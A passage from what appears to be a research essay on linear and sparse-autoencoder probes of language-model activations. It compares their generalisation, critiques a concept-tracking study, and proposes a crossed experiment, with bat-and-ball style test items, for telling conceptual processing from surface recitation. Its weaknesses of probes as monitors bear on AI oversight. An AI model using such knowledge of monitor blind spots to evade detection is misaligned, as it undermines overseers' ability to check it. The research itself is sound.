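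In one study, researchers picked the method that did best on validation examples for each dataset, then measured its performance on new examples. Adding sparse-autoencoder probes to the candidates slightly lowered the average result. These probes were chosen for only 14 datasets. They gave no overall benefit when training examples were few or one class was rare. When training data was mislabelled, ordinary logistic regression did better than they did in a direct comparison.

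On eight datasets with altered test examples, ordinary probes often generalised better too. In one task, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" in English texts with an AUROC of 0.99, but only 0.64 on French translations of them. It didn't respond at all to the French phrase, unlike the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which worked across languages.

The measured advantage of sparse-autoencoder probes also depended on the baseline. Sparse-autoencoder probes that combined features from every token beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of 60 datasets. When Kantamneni and colleagues used every token for the ordinary probes too, that share fell to 8.7%.

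*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which features contributed to a probe's reading. One feature contributed on 71 reasoning prompts and no memorisation prompts, but even it didn't generalise into a stable predictor, because the markers of reasoning varied from prompt to prompt. This is consistent with the token-insertion tests, in which many supposed reasoning features responded to a few inserted words.

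### Following a concept through a longer text

A monitor would have to track a concept as it appears and disappears. Abdelwahab and colleagues tested this with 50 stories for each concept. Every story had three ten-sentence paragraphs without the concept, joined by two sentences that contained it. The probes, trained on short texts, gave a new reading after each word.

In Llama-3-8B, the first probe's average reading for ambition across stories rose above 0.5 in the two joining sentences and fell afterwards. A second probe, which read the average activation over the whole story so far, did not show this pattern. The researchers took the difference as evidence that the model does more than accumulate words.

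The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because any average over hundreds of words would dilute a single sentence. A fairer baseline would apply a words-only classifier to each sentence separately. It might track the concept well, since averaged word vectors detected ambition in 87% of short texts. The published curve is also averaged over 50 stories and smoothed over ten words, so it doesn't show how often the probe would raise a false alarm in a single story.

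### A crossed experiment

None of these studies labels a question by what happens when its meaning changes, which is how surface continuation shows itself. An experiment that did so could start from well-known puzzles and vary their wording and meaning independently:

| | Familiar wording | Unfamiliar wording |
|---|---|---|
| Original meaning | A bat and a ball cost $1.10. The bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? (5 cents) | Someone pays 110 cents for a kettle and a spoon. The kettle's price exceeds the spoon's by 100 cents. How much was the spoon? (5 cents) |
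| Changed meaning | A bat and a ball cost $1.10. The bat costs $1.00. What does the ball cost? (10 cents) | Someone pays 110 cents for a kettle and a spoon. The kettle's price is 100 cents. How much was the spoon? (10 cents) |

A model that recites the famous answer would say "5 cents" in the lower left cell. For each wording, researchers would write ten such changes of meaning with nearly the same vocabulary. If the model solved the original, it would count as conceptual when the model also solved at least nine of the ten changed versions, and as surface when it solved at most three. The researchers would discard everything in between and give the probe activations only from correctly answered originals.

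Researchers would then choose equal numbers of conceptual and surface cases within both familiar and unfamiliar wording, so a probe that only detected familiar wording would score at chance. Surface cases in unfamiliar wording would be the hardest to find, because the model has less to recite. The two classes should also match in length and difficulty, since questions that a model solves in every version are probably easier.

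A probe could be trained on arithmetic and logic puzzles, then tested on chemistry questions. It would be compared with a text classifier and with the model's own token probabilities, since the model's confidence alone might distinguish conceptual processing from surface pattern continuation. With 400 chemistry questions, guessing would score between about 45% and 55% in 19 out of 20 trials, so even a modest effect would be visible.

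| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The probe does no better than one trained on shuffled labels | This probe can't read the distinction at the chosen layer and token. The activations may still contain it in another form. |
| The probe works until the researchers balance the wording | It detects familiar text. |
| The text classifier or the token probabilities do as well | A monitor could use them and wouldn't need a probe. |
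| The probe beats both on puzzles but not on chemistry | It has learned cues specific to its training subjects, and would need new labels for each subject. |
| The probe beats both in each wording and on chemistry | The activations contain a sign of conceptual processing that isn't tied to one wording or subject. Patching or steering would still have to show that the model uses it. |

Researchers would have to relabel the questions for each new model to test whether a positive result holds there, because one model may recite the answer to a puzzle that another works out.
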